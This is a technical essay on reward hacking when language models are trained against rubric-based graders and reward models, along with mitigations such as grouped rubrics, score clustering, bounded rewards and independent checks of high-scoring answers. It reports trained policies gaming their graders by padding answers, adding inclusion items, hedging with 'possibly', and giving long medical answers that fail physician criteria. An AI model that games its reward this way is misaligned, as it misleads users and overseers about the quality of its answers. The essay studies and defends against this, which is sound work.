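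Real judgments show the same effect. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) had judges compare every possible pair in a subset of English essays. The adaptive method gave a reliability of 0.97, but the full set of comparisons gave about 0.8. A non-adaptive study gave about 0.7, yet its scores agreed slightly better with an examiner's marks.

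Adaptive pairing gets more information from each judgment by comparing items close in quality. But *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that concern about inflated reliability led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and another to stop investigating an adaptive system. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* reports that disagreement about what counts as quality can also inflate the reliability statistic.

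A developer who runs tournaments among AI responses could make the same mistake by judging the ranking only from the comparisons that produced it. It is safer to set aside randomly chosen pairs of top responses, have independent experts compare them, and count how often the ranking predicts the experts' choices.

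## When finer distinctions at the top reward the wrong thing

Harder criteria and well-chosen comparisons make a grader more precise near the top of the scale, but that helps only if the grader measures quality. Fisher information describes how sharply the criteria separate responses along whatever trait the criteria jointly measure, which could be length, coverage or style. In that case, a more precise grader trains the policy more efficiently toward that trait instead of quality.

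### Criteria that favor one kind of response

Exam designers use the term *differential item functioning* for a related problem, in which test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. For instance, a mathematics question about cricket scores may be easier for students who follow the game. Such a question violates the assumption that a single ability governs every answer.

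In grading, the two groups could be padded and concise responses. Suppose a judge treats padding as if it added 1.5 units of quality. On a criterion with a = 1.5 and a difficulty of 2, a concise answer at θ = 2 passes 50% of the time and an equally good padded one passes 90% of the time. A padded answer at θ = 1.5 is worse than a concise one at θ = 2, but the judge scores it as if it were at θ = 3. Under the ten-criterion rubric described earlier, these two answers tie 71% of the time and the padded one scores higher 24% of the time. With the five harder criteria added, the padded one scores higher 81% of the time.

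The usual test for differential item functioning compares members of the two groups who have the same total score, so it detects only items that favor one group more than the rest of the exam does. If every criterion favors padding equally, so does the total score, and the test detects nothing. An IRT model would also fit the verdicts well, with θ representing quality plus padding. To find the bias, a developer has to match responses on a measure of quality that doesn't come from the rubric.

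### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify correctness, or that forbid something, had 8.6%. After training, the share of criteria the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

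The answers also became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. A longer answer can contain more errors without having a higher error rate. But in the run where judges without a rubric preferred the starting model, they also rated the trained model's factual correctness 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale. Its conciseness rating fell by 2.91 points, and only its completeness rating rose, by 1.07. The evidence linking these losses to the balance of criteria is only correlational, because no training run tested whether changing the balance would remove them.

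Refining a rubric by comparing strong answers could make the imbalance worse, since it is easier to notice what one answer includes than what another sensibly leaves out. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues got better video scripts from criteria about flaws than from criteria about desirable qualities.

HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on inclusion. Physicians wrote its criteria, but a higher score can still partly reflect longer and more complete answers.

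Judge errors add to the problem. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured what share of them, by weight, a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so the policy's latest gains were mostly false. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

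Fan and Yoon (*MetaRubric*, 2026) report the same divergence with newer judges. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with either GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both runs, the training reward rose while scores from a stricter panel, which counted a criterion as satisfied only if all three judges agreed, fell. That rule lowers every score, but it doesn't explain why scores fell during training.

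To find out what the training judges were responding to, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Deleting the required content therefore lowered these rates by only 11 and 25 percentage points compared with deleting generic statements. One criterion required asking for the patient's location, and the judge gave credit to a response that only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

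MetaRubric scores each criterion three times: for whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. It uses the lowest of the three scores. The full method also rewrites and reweights criteria during training. On the accuracy criteria of the hard HealthBench prompts, three models scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher with the full method than with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points in the one model tested. Each result comes from a single training run.

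### Combining the same criteria differently

Even with accurate verdicts, a weighted total lets a response make up for a missed emergency referral with several easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much of the damage comes from adding up criteria. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training with a weighted total raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria.

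The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming another relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the drop from deleting the key advice was no larger than noise.

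Their alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of medical care. A group earns its weight only if the response satisfies every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group k, $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 if not. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the group's credit for an error such as delaying urgent care. In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and gives one verdict.

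| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted total | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted total, answers about 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only the way the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered 38%, but it still declined with both. ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's, but length alone wasn't the cause of the decline, since shorter answers hardly helped. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. The rest of the loss may come from both what the rubrics leave out and the groups themselves, since the groups' weights are still added together.

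All-or-nothing groups lose little precision at the top. If the five harder criteria in the ten-criterion rubric form one group, they keep only 16% of their information at θ = 0 but 90% at θ = 2. An excellent response rarely fails more than one of them, so a count and an all-or-nothing verdict give almost the same information about it. However, grouping makes the reward more sensitive to judge mistakes. If the judge checks the five criteria separately and wrongly fails each 2% of the time, a perfect response loses the whole group's credit about 10% of the time. Grouping also creates ties. When the researchers merged everything into a single group, about two thirds of rollout groups had identical rewards.

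The harm depends on the kind of task. With a weighted total, appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but rose by 16 in writing. On ResearchQA, where broad coverage is part of the goal, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted total.

### Treating close scores as ties

A developer can instead stop rewarding differences that the grader can't support. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reward models, which almost never give two responses the same score. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers when the question asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. A popular reward model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, slightly below a wrong answer at −18.8.

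One method runs the reward model several times with a few of its internal connections randomly switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. It groups responses whose scores are probably close enough together into clusters, then gives the clusters whole-number rewards in order. Responses in the same cluster get exactly the same reward, so they stay tied after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

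One experiment shows that small score differences can reflect hedging rather than correctness. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers, 80% of which differed in correctness. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores soon put "possibly" in almost every sentence, and its correctness fell. Clustering the scores limited the hedging and preserved correctness. Clipping the extreme scores worked when hedging pairs made up 10% of the data but failed badly at 20%.

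With four existing reward models, clustering improved the trained policy in 10 of 24 comparisons and never made it significantly worse. The threshold for significance was lenient, at one standard deviation over three runs, and one run with clustering failed completely on mathematics.

Clustering also discards some real differences. With the reward model GRM, it raised the share of equally good pairs treated as ties from 41% to 79%, but lowered the share of unequal pairs ordered correctly from 97% to 83%. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that clustering could slow learning. Their theory assumes that responses fall into a limited number of quality levels, with real ties inside each level. If excellent responses differ by small but real amounts, clustering removes the differences a finer grader is meant to find.

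### Rewards that level off

A gentler method keeps the order of the scores but shrinks the gaps near the top. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the reward model's score r with

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a response from the starting model. This is Rasch's curve with the starting model's response as the item, so the method deliberately builds in a ceiling effect. Moving from level with the reference to one point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward. Moving from four points ahead to five adds 0.01.

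Fu and colleagues tested a bounded reward with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. After one pass through the data, a small model trained on the raw scores won only 0.1% of comparisons with its starting model, after correcting for length. With the bounded reward, it won 70.8%. The difference is so large because training on the raw scores had collapsed completely. The bounded reward mainly kept the model good for longer, which makes the exact stopping point less important. It hardly improved the best model from any point in training.

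The effect was smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because GRPO has no critic to destabilize. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes much of the shrinking. A developer who wants a bounded reward to limit small differences in GRPO probably has to drop this division or give nearly tied responses exactly equal rewards.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measures the tradeoff in using a different bounded reward. Training Qwen3-1.7B only to satisfy checkable instructions raised the share it satisfied from 22.2% to 41.4% but cut its response-quality score from 3.98 to 2.16. The bounded reward gives a bonus only to responses whose likelihood under a reference model is neither too low nor too high. Training with it kept quality at 4.01, but the share of instructions satisfied rose only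 to 28.8%, a gain about a third as large. Without the upper limit on likelihood, quality fell to 3.51.

### Caps on best-of-n

In best-of-n sampling, shrinking the gaps between scores doesn't change which response is selected, because only the order matters. Gui and colleagues cap the number of samples instead. They used half of the prompts to find reward models whose highest-scoring responses were worse than average, chose the best n for those models, and tested the choice on the other half. Compared with always using 32 samples, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations of reward model and task, and by 9.2 points over the six that had this problem.

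Another option is *soft best-of-n*, which picks a response at random but favors high scores. A rank-based version gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six, nearly as much as the caps. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots. The better settings beat no selection by 8 to 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. The right softness also depended on the kind of error in the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* derives the best setting, which is the point where sharper selection stops raising the true reward. Finding that point requires some measure of the true reward, such as a better judge that is too expensive for routine use. Gui and colleagues' caps likewise needed known correct answers.

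### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues proposed Rubric Dropout for the medical and science runs described earlier. It removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. All responses in a rollout group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only in the steps that keep that criterion.

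Removing about half the criteria raised the average score that the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Smaller models gained between 0 and 3.4 points. Peak scores in medicine barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. It didn't prevent the decline, and the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none.

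By the standards of item response theory, randomly removing criteria at each step should make training worse. Removing a random half of the ten-criterion rubric halves the average information, which raises the standard error at θ = 2 from 1.26 to about 1.8. Two excellent responses that differ on only one criterion tie in half of the steps. The policy still did better by the stronger judge's standard, so the precision of the rubric scores wasn't what limited quality in these runs.

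Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, the variance-based reweighting described earlier. In medicine, it scored 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, and it scored lower at every checkpoint they compared. The share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected rose from 40.4% to 42.2%. Yazdani and colleagues had found that POW3R helped slightly, but they measured how many rubric criteria the trained model satisfied. Both results can be true if the extra weight went to criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the 1.2-point gap could also be chance.

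### When to sharpen and when to cap

The earlier comparison of three graders offers a rough way to weigh the two options. Compared with tying the top tenth, ranking it correctly raised the trained policy's average quality by 0.032 at a KL divergence of 3, and ranking it in reverse lowered quality by the same amount. On those figures, a developer should sharpen the distinctions at the top if they think the resulting ranking is even slightly more likely to be correct than reversed.

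Wrong distinctions can do more harm in real training than in that example, where the policy can only choose among responses that the starting model already writes fairly often. A trained policy can learn to write answers that the starting model almost never produces, such as a 10,900-character answer about a baby's fever. In the medical runs, appropriateness fell to less than half its starting level. Without independent evidence about how the top responses rank, a cap is safer because it can only prevent the improvement that finer distinctions would have brought, while a wrong distinction can undo earlier progress.

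But a cap is a poor permanent solution. It leaves the two answers about the girl's eye tied even though a physician might clearly prefer one, and a cap on the total score doesn't protect against errors below it. MetaRubric's gains suggest that some of the harm comes from verdicts that better checking can fix. If an independent check confirms that the finer criteria usually pick the better of two high-scoring responses, a cap discards that information for no obvious benefit.

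### Checking the order among high scorers

A check on randomly chosen pairs would miss most of the problem. A grader that reverses the order of the top tenth of responses and ranks everything else correctly still orders 99% of random pairs correctly, because both responses come from the top tenth in only 1% of pairs. The check has to sample pairs in which both responses score high and the new criteria put one ahead. Independent evaluators then compare the two responses without seeing the rubric or the scores. As with a single criterion, if the evaluators agree with the new criteria modestly more often than chance, about 110 independent comparisons would usually show it.

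Checking only high scorers also makes a better judge affordable. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one used in training. If the training judge still scored every response and the stronger judge checked only the top two of every eight, the total cost of judging would be 6 times as high as with the training judge alone. Checking only a sample of prompts would cost far less.

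The evaluators' independence matters more than their strength. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge recorded a gain on one set of criteria and a loss on the other, so held-out criteria are useful only if they measure something different from the training rubric. A second list of facts to include would probably give the same result as the first. Judges without a rubric can disagree too. When two of them compared the trained model's science answers with the untrained model's, one preferred the untrained model on 1.2% of prompts and the other on 90.3%, so a developer who used only one of them would have been confident in whichever result it gave.

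Experts are the better reference where they are available, although they also disagree. In Fu and colleagues' study, two authors compared the same 200 pairs of ordinary chatbot replies and agreed on 78%. Experts would probably agree less often on pairs of excellent answers, so some pairs should be judged by several raters who are allowed to call a tie. If the experts mostly call the pairs equal, the new criteria are separating responses that should have tied.

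Evaluators should also split the results by length, as in a test for differential item functioning. If the experts agree with the grader much less often when the higher-scoring answer is longer, the grader is probably rewarding length. The same split works for other suspected traits, such as the number of headings or disclaimers.

A simpler warning sign needs no judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the policy was to produce those answers without the rubric. In four runs, this gap shrank as the panel's rubric score rose, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. However, the panel used the same rubric, so this signal can reveal a judge that gives false credit but not a rubric that omits something important.

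One check before training isn't enough, because the top responses change as the policy trains. When the researchers retrained the medical model with a weighted total, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. A developer who tested only the finished model would have found the problem after most of the drop had happened.
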